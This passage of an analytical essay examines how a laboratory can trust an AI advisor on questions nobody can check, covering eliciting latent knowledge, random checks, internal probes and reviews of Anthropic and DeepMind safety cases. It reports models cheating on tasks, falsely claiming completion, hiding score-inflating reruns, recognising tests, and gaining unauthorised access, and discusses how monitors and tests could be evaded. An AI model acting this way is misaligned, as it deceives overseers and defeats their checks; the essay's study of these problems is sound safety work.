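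The legislators are also among the people who are supposed to make the value judgment. If the advisor influences their decision, it is no longer just supplying facts. Greenblatt wants AI systems to remain under the control of some group of humans, possibly part of the US government. An AI system that lobbied that government would be trying to change the minds of its own overseers. A good factual record is not a reason to trust the advisor with lobbying, because an advisor that accurately predicts how each legislator will react to each message is also better able to manipulate them. The laboratory could restrict the advisor to publishing its estimates and leave the lobbying to people, though it would lose some speed and probably some influence.

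The advisor's factual record can support conditional advice as well as estimates of risk. For example, the advisor might say that a plan breaks a limit the board has already set, and people can check many examples of such advice. The record can also support predictions of what people would decide. Testers could ask panels of citizens to spend a weekend on each of 50 decisions, and score the advisor's forecasts of their votes. If the advisor did well, its forecasts would be useful when there was no time to convene a panel. But an accurate forecast of a vote can still be bad advice. An advisor in 1790 that correctly forecast every panel's vote against political rights for women would have given terrible advice by most people's standards today.

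## Advisors that answer differently when no check is expected

A laboratory can use test results to judge an advisor's answers to uncheckable questions only if the advisor treats those questions the same way as the test questions. An advisor that treats them differently could answer every test question correctly and still give worthless answers wherever nobody can check them.

Suppose the advisor wrongly reports that the safety argument for the new model is sound. It may have found a flaw and left it out to get the laboratory to deploy the model, which would be strategic deception, a form of scheming. Or it may have had no such aim, and learned to write reports that look confident and thorough because graders gave them higher marks. It may also have read the first 300 pages carefully and skimmed the rest, because nobody could tell the difference during training.

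The laboratory would receive the same report whether the advisor had skimmed or was being deceptive, but the remedies differ. An advisor that merely skimmed might find the flaw if asked to reread page 2,400, while a deceptive one would have a reason to hide the flaw from any check it could foresee.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how developers could train a model to report what it knows when people cannot observe it themselves. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and mechanical defences. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and a few would result in the diamond being stolen while the camera still showed it in place.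 To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering.

To ask the system whether the diamond is still there, developers could add a reporter, a component that answers questions using the system's internal workings. But they can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer, for instance because a weaker AI system ran the vault and any tampering was obvious.

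Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the system has computed into human terms. If the system tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether the diamond is in the vault. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead.

| What happens | Camera shows | Human checker | Direct translator | Human simulator |
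|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief covers the camera and takes it | Black screen | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief feeds the camera a false picture and takes it | Diamond | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

Suppose the developers train on 1,000 cases like those in the top three rows. Both reporters can get all 1,000 right, so the scores give no reason to prefer either, as with the two hypotheses about the laboratory's advisor. If the people labelling the cases make 10 mistakes, the scores favour the human simulator, which repeats the mistakes and gets 1,000, while the direct translator gets 990.

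Extra cameras would expose some false pictures. Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they do not want to rely on them. A more capable system might find plans that fool every sensor, and the researchers consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

Christiano and colleagues were looking for training methods that work even in the worst case. They find it plausible that a real model could turn out to be a direct translator without any special effort, because it already has the facts and translating them may be the most natural way to answer. But the developers could not confirm this from the training scores. The laboratory has the same problem if its advisor has learned to predict what expert reviewers would conclude about a safety argument.

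### What selection for approval leaves behind

Training on human feedback removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining mistakes are therefore mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose an advisor makes 100 errors in a batch of reports, 80 of them conspicuous and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the conspicuous errors and 10% of the subtle ones, for a total of 74. Suppose each round of training removes exactly the errors they caught. After one round, 26 errors remain, and 18 of them are subtle. After three rounds, about 15 remain, almost all subtle, and reviewers would catch only one or two of them.

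Training has cut this advisor's errors to about a seventh of what they were. But the number that reviewers catch has fallen nearly fiftyfold, so the advisor's record makes the improvement look much larger than it is.

The real effect could be worse, because training might also replace obvious errors with subtle ones. Human researchers write for approval too, though Bowkis and colleagues think the pressure on them is weaker. AI systems also produce more work, and hurried reviewers miss more errors. If AI systems begin to design their own measures of safety, a flaw that reviewers miss in one measure would affect all later research that tries to improve scores on it.

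### Cheating and overselling in 2026

Most current evidence comes from tasks that people can check. This includes the 2026 results mentioned earlier, the 45% rate of attempted cheating by Claude Opus 4.7 and the 29% rate of false completion claims by GPT-5.5. People can check these results because any claim to have solved an impossible coding task is false.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute had tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute had not prompted them to cheat. It counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the permitted scope of the task. It treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the transcripts may miss some cases.

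Cheating can also distort estimates of what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how the group detected and counted cheating attempts.

Some newer models cheat much less. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another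 team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

The 0.8% rate is not directly comparable with the 45% rate, because these tasks are possible to complete. It does suggest that a developer can make detectable cheating very rare. A model with a low rate may be more honest in general, or its training may have removed mainly the kinds of cheating that graders notice. Gray Swan's test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it can count only the cheating it detects.

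Epoch AI set a research task closer to what the laboratory wants from its advisor. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable's did not help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the result. Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own.

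Both write-ups also described in detail new methods that did little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those methods. According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups were not directly untrue. People could check the scores, but Epoch's researchers had to go through the work themselves to learn how original the methods were and why the scores had risen. A laboratory that read only the write-ups would have been misled on both points.

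Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in April 2026, deals most directly with work that is hard to check. Greenblatt, who had mainly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, found that the models often skipped the harder parts of large tasks, played down problems and claimed to have finished. For example, one model ran a script to set up new machines, got errors showing that the setup had failed, and reported that the task was done. On conceptual and writing tasks, which are hard to check with a program, the models barely seemed to try.

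Greenblatt does not think these models had a hidden plan. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically said right away that they had not, which a model with a hidden plan would have little reason to do. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded them for appearing to succeed, because graders did a poor job on tasks that are hard to check. The institute found that most models would not admit to cheating, which is a reason not to rely on direct questions, but asking them takes almost no effort and seems worthwhile.

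This is one researcher's experience, on unusually demanding work, with models that developers have since replaced. Greenblatt acknowledges that some of the failures may reflect a lack of ability. He gives a 70% chance that these exact problems will be greatly reduced within a year, but thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking an answer may not be much easier than producing it.

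The laboratory therefore has no good estimate of how often its advisor would mislead it about an uncheckable question. The rates measured on checkable tasks may not apply, partly because an uncheckable question has no scoring program to exploit. But a confident report can still impress a reader, and the advisor is less likely to be caught. A model that oversells its work when people can check it is unlikely to become more candid when they can't.

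### Recognising a test

Models can sometimes tell a test from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript higher about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

Newer models are probably better at recognizing when they are being tested. Greenblatt concluded from Anthropic's own documents that its Mythos Preview model was more aware of its situation than earlier ones. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, which strongly suggests they knew they were being evaluated.

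A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. But suppose the laboratory's advisor behaves perfectly in tests it recognises and misleads people half the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of 200 tests, it will mistake the other 40 for real use and fail about 20 of them, so it will pass about 90% overall. If it recognises 99%, it will fail only about one test and pass about 99.5%, even though it still misleads people half the time in real use.

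### Random and delayed checks

If an advisor cannot tell which answers people will check, it has no basis for treating those answers differently. Suppose the laboratory can afford a thorough check of 5 reports in 100, and picks them at random after the advisor has written them all. If overselling adds g to the advisor's training score when nobody notices, and costs it L when somebody does, then honesty earns more on average when

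0.05 × L > 0.95 × g,

so the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain. Random checks also give an estimate of how often the advisor misleads. If it does so in 10% of its reports, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one.

The thorough check has to catch errors that ordinary reviewers miss, or it will approve the same misleading reports. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into coding tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes one, without a human or AI judge. It also tests whether warning a model about some shortcuts prevents it from using others not mentioned in the warning. The laboratory could add a detectable shortcut to a review that nobody can grade. It would then learn whether the advisor had cheated, though not whether an honest review was correct.

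Delayed checks can cover forecasts and research questions that people will settle later. The laboratory could seal the advisor's answers and score them in two years. The scores would come too late for the decision, but they could guide how the laboratory trains later models.

A question that nobody will ever be able to answer has no chance of being checked, however the laboratory chooses its sample. Random checks can still help with such questions if the advisor cannot tell them from checkable ones, but the advisor may find it easy to tell them apart. Questions with known answers tend to be about finished research, planted flaws and sealed copies of the cluster, while the laboratory's hardest questions are about real credentials, the next ten years and arguments too long for any expert to assess. A program like the one Ben-David and colleagues used to tell old questions from new ones would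 probably separate the two sets quite well.

The laboratory can make its test questions look more like the real ones and see whether another program can still tell them apart. If the program does no better than chance, random checks become more informative. A very capable advisor may still notice something the program missed, such as the fact that no human could know the answer. A deceptive advisor might also ignore a later penalty if one false answer could help another AI system escape human control.

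### Evidence from inside the model

Developers might be able to detect a mismatch between what an advisor knows and what it reports, even if they cannot judge whether the report is correct. This evidence could be more useful than a longer track record. One approach is to train a small detector on the model's internal activity to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true.

Researchers must train the detector on statements whose truth they already know, so they face the same ambiguity as with the two reporters. The detector may have learned to pick up what the model expects people to believe. Researchers could test for this by staging 50 thefts in which a false picture fools the people who label the videos, while a hidden second camera records what happened. If the detector reports a theft in 48 of the 50 cases, it is tracking more than the labellers' opinions. That would be good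 evidence about the kinds of deception that researchers can stage, but they can't run the same test on a question that no human can answer, because they would have no correct answer to compare with the detector's output.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter might earn this reward by changing its answers in some irrelevant way, so developers would still need to know whether the change was right.

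Developers also have to keep the detector out of training. If they train the advisor until the detector stops raising alarms, the advisor's remaining false statements will tend to be the ones the detector misses.

### Independently trained advisors

A second advisor could review the first one's report, but the review would add little if both tended to miss the same flaws. Bowkis and colleagues list several possible causes of shared mistakes, including training on the same data and with the same system for scoring answers.

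The reviewer also must not be swayed by the first advisor's account of its own work. Greenblatt found AI reviewers useful on fairly simple cases, but they often missed cheating unless their instructions specified the kind to look for. They believed some write-ups that falsely claimed a model had achieved something, and they could prefer runs that cheated to runs that had made more real progress. They also tended to be less critical when the model they were reviewing had written their instructions. The laboratory should therefore write those instructions itself and give the reviewer the underlying work without the first advisor's summary.

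Redwood Research notes in its post on deference that having many AI systems check each piece of work may be adequate when none of them is trustworthy alone, but that this slows the work. The delay seems acceptable for a single decision as important as the laboratory's.

Advisors from different companies probably share fewer causes of error than copies of one model. The large differences in Gray Swan's results suggest that companies' training methods vary widely in how much cheating they leave in the models. But human approval has shaped all of these models to some extent. If nearly every expert would make the same mistake about a safety argument, separately trained advisors could all repeat it, and the laboratory would see only that they agreed. The laboratory would learn more if the advisors disagreed, because it could then ask each one which step it disputes and have experts examine that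 step.

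## How these obstacles combine in one safety assessment

When developers assess a real model, they usually meet several of these obstacles at once, often within a single claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings considers the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated this risk as low, up from its earlier rating of very low.

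Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research, planting flaws in code to help a later model, or copying itself to computers outside the company. The most important claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If that is right, Anthropic would probably have caught a model with dangerous aims, so not having caught one is evidence that there is none.

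### Anthropic's claims and the five obstacles

Anthropic does not sort its claims by what prevents people from checking them, but each one meets at least one of the five obstacles.

| Anthropic's claim | What people could check | Obstacles to checking the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Whether models get past monitors when told to try | Never tested on a model that hides its ability; beyond evaluators |
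| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | How often known misbehaviour occurs | Catastrophes too rare; values decide what counts as harm |
| Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is very unlikely | Whether tests expose models trained to misbehave | Never tested with a real chance to seize control; beyond evaluators |
| Expected harm from unknown misalignment in particular contexts is low | Behaviour in contexts that testers think of | Never tested in other contexts; triggers too rare |
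| Safeguards are likely to limit harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | How many staged attacks the monitors catch | Never tested on real attacks; planted flaws may show too late |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | How staff respond in drills | Never tested |
| The threat modelling is sufficient | Whether a newly proposed danger is on the list | Beyond evaluators, who may all overlook the same danger |
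| Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Whether reviewers notice planted changes | Real attempts too rare |

The overall rating also depends on values, because someone has to decide how much risk still counts as low.

Anthropic's argument about safeguards combines measurement and judgment. For harm that people could still reverse, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them where monitors were watching, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff could then limit the damage. Suppose monitors cover 70% of a model's work and catch half of the staged attacks there. If real attacks are equally easy to catch, each attempt has a 35% chance of detection. The chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts is then 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or about 99%, but if the model makes only one attempt, the chance is 35%. Anthropic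 can use staged attacks to measure how good its monitors are, but not how often a model with dangerous aims would attempt harm.

Coverage can also be incomplete. One episode that thezvi criticizes in *Anthropic Risk Report* involved unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources and ran without monitoring.

Even when transcripts exist, people may not find what is in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The search missed a fourth case, from January. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then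 scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. That is fairly reassuring about this kind of incident, but the January case went unnoticed for months because of how people had searched, without the model having to hide anything.

Claims about known misalignment also depend on when the developer stops looking for it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of these runs when it published the Risk Report, and it released its own analysis in late October.

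### METR's agreement and its doubts

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could examine the reasoning and some evidence that the public could not see, but they depended on Anthropic's account of its tests. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process.

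Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

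A reviewer can consistently accept Anthropic's conclusion and still doubt its methods. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 20% chance that the risk is high, and thinks Anthropic's methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time if the risk is low and 80% of the time if it is high. A "low" rating then reduces the reviewer's estimate of the chance of high risk only from 20% to about 17%. The reviewer could still be confident that the risk is low given separate evidence that the models were not capable enough to carry out a catastrophic plan.

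Limited capability is probably the easiest of these reasons to check, because testers can watch a model attempt long and difficult tasks. It is also the least likely to last, since developers are working to make models more capable. Once a model could carry out such a plan, the assessment would have to rely on the safeguards and alignment evidence that METR trusted less. The alignment evidence would be even weaker if the model could recognise tests, a concern METR (2026) had already raised in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

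### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims. The case relied almost entirely on the model's limited capability. Under their threat model, a scheming AI system would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to have situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of its surroundings. Their tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

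The test results are the easier part to check. DeepMind released the tests, so other researchers can run them and dispute the scoring. The tests measure what the model can do now, so checking the results doesn't require waiting ten years or risking a disaster. People still have to judge whether the test tasks resemble real scheming closely enough, and whether the model performed as well as it could.

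The claim that scheming requires the stealth of a top human is much harder to check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind had argued that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found no case studies or formal threat modelling behind this premise and considered it an intuitive analogy.

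They also looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both incidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls, not stealth.

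Both events were accidents, so they are not direct evidence that a scheming model could cause similar harm on purpose. The Knight Capital loss was also below $1 billion, the reviewers' threshold for a severe financial loss. But the CrowdStrike case is a strong objection to the premise, because a saboteur might need to get only one harmful change past a reviewer and could make it look like an ordinary mistake.

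The reviewers had to choose their own definition of severe harm because the safety case did not include one. Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts as severe. Leaving that judgment to society is reasonable, but nobody can assess a claim about severe harm until someone has made that judgment. The scope was also unclear, because "internal deployment" could mean use by a few research teams or across a company with about 185,000 employees.

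More testing would not fix the weaker premise. Suppose there is an 80% chance that DeepMind is right about what scheming requires and, if so, a 95% chance that the tests correctly show the model lacks what is required. The argument then has a 76% chance of being sound. Raising the 95% to 99.9% would increase that only to about 80%. As with the argument about particle colliders, a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so the chance that the argument is unsound is not the chance of a catastrophe.

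Barrett and colleagues also wanted the safety case to state what would make it invalid. DeepMind's argument relies on models lacking certain abilities, but developers are working to give models some of them, such as situational awareness, which makes products more useful. The argument avoids the hard problem of proving that a model has good aims, but it may hold for only a short time.

### Dividing the question into parts

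Both developers divided a question that nobody could check into smaller ones, which makes their assessments much easier to criticise. If DeepMind had published only its verdict, outsiders could hardly have identified the premise about stealth as a weak point. Dividing the question also shows where further work would help. For example, Anthropic can measure how often its monitors catch staged attacks, though it cannot directly measure the risk of catastrophe.

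However, some of the parts may be as uncheckable as the original question. A developer who has tested a model in a thousand situations may still have to judge how it will behave when it could really escape control, where there is no room for mistakes. The list of parts may also be incomplete. Barrett and colleagues noticed that DeepMind's risk categories did not cover combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also misaligned. They also described how staff who relied too much on AI might let safety systems deteriorate, which a later model could exploit.

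Someone also has to recombine the parts, and small errors in the same direction can compound. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and the developer gives each a 10% chance if the previous ones have happened. The combined probability is 1 in 10,000. If each estimate should have been 30%, the combined probability is about 1 in 123, which is 81 times as high. An assessor might not object to any single estimate, since 10% and 30% can both pass for "unlikely".

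Anthropic mostly states likelihoods in words rather than numbers, which makes it harder to follow how it combines them. It concludes that unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", but its four supporting claims are more cautious. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately misaligned models and an examination of the training process each make it only "somewhat unlikely". Four cautious claims can justify a more confident conclusion if they are independent. But the claims based on earlier models and the alignment assessment both assume that a misaligned model would not have been able to hide its misalignment, so both could easily be wrong for the same reason.

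### Correlated evidence

Related errors can mislead whoever writes the overall assessment, just as they can mislead the judge of a debate. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is correct and states its own uncertainty accurately. AI researchers may also produce so many studies that nobody can trace how the results depend on each other.

Suppose ten papers each have a 50% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it about once in 1,000 cases. But if all ten assume that a scheming model would behave differently in some measurable way, and that assumption is wrong 10% of the time, they all miss it in at least 1 case in 10.

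Ninety more papers of the same kind would leave that figure at about 1 in 10. One paper that did not share the assumption would cut it to about 1 in 20, even if that paper had a 50% chance of missing the danger. But people may not know what assumptions their studies share.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent shared assumptions explicitly. It is a diagram whose nodes are claims or pieces of evidence, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second node's probabilities depend on the first. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When someone enters a new result, the network updates its other probabilities using Bayes' rule.

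Suppose the laboratory estimates that its new model has a 5% chance of being severely misaligned, and that a misaligned model would have a 10% chance of being able to hide its misalignment. If a misaligned model could not hide it, the laboratory's tests would catch the model 90% of the time and its monitors 80% of the time, independently. If it could, neither would ever catch it.

The chance that a misaligned model gets past both checks is then

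0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118.

If a safe model always passes, two clean results reduce the estimated chance of misalignment from 5% to about 0.6%. Treating the checks as independent would have given about 0.3%, which is too low because a model able to fool one check can also fool the other.

The network helps show which estimates most affect the final figure. If better monitors caught 99% of misaligned models that could not hide, the figure would fall only from about 0.62% to 0.53%. If the chance that a misaligned model could hide were 30% instead of 10%, the figure would rise from 0.62% to about 1.6%. The laboratory would therefore learn more from studying whether models can hide than from improving its monitors against models that cannot.

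But the laboratory cannot use the network to decide between 10% and 30%. The network also omits any dependency that nobody thought to include. The laboratory assumed that every misaligned model was equally likely to hide its aims, though those with the most dangerous aims might also be the best at hiding them. Bayesian networks prevent errors in combining judgments and make it easier to see where people disagree, but much of the result still depends on judgments that nobody can check. Reporting 0.62% might make those judgments look more exact than they are.

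### Judgment left after external review

External reviewers can find mistakes that the developer had no incentive to look for. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and offered too few response options. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

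A reader can easily check whether a survey response was miscounted, but not how important the survey is. Barrett and colleagues tried to make such judgments more rigorous with confirmation theory, which measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. The two reviewers who did the work found it valuable because it made them look at the evidence in different ways, but they could not use the results directly.

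Better access doesn't remove the need for judgment either. In November, METR reported on automated research at Anthropic after seeing extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite unsure about it. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside readers have to rely partly on METR's judgment.

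Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment. An AI reviewer may well catch missing steps and inconsistencies, which people can then confirm. But a favourable review from Claude would be much weaker evidence if Claude models were better at concealing their aims than Anthropic believes. The tests and the monitoring also depend on the assumption that they aren't, so the review would add little support for that assumption, which is where the assessment needs it most.

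The laboratory could estimate how much its assessment depends on judgment by having two review teams combine the same evidence separately. If one team puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 20, most of the difference must come from how they weighed the evidence. The teams could then compare their networks to find the estimate or arrow on which they disagree. Agreement would be less informative, because the teams may share an assumption.
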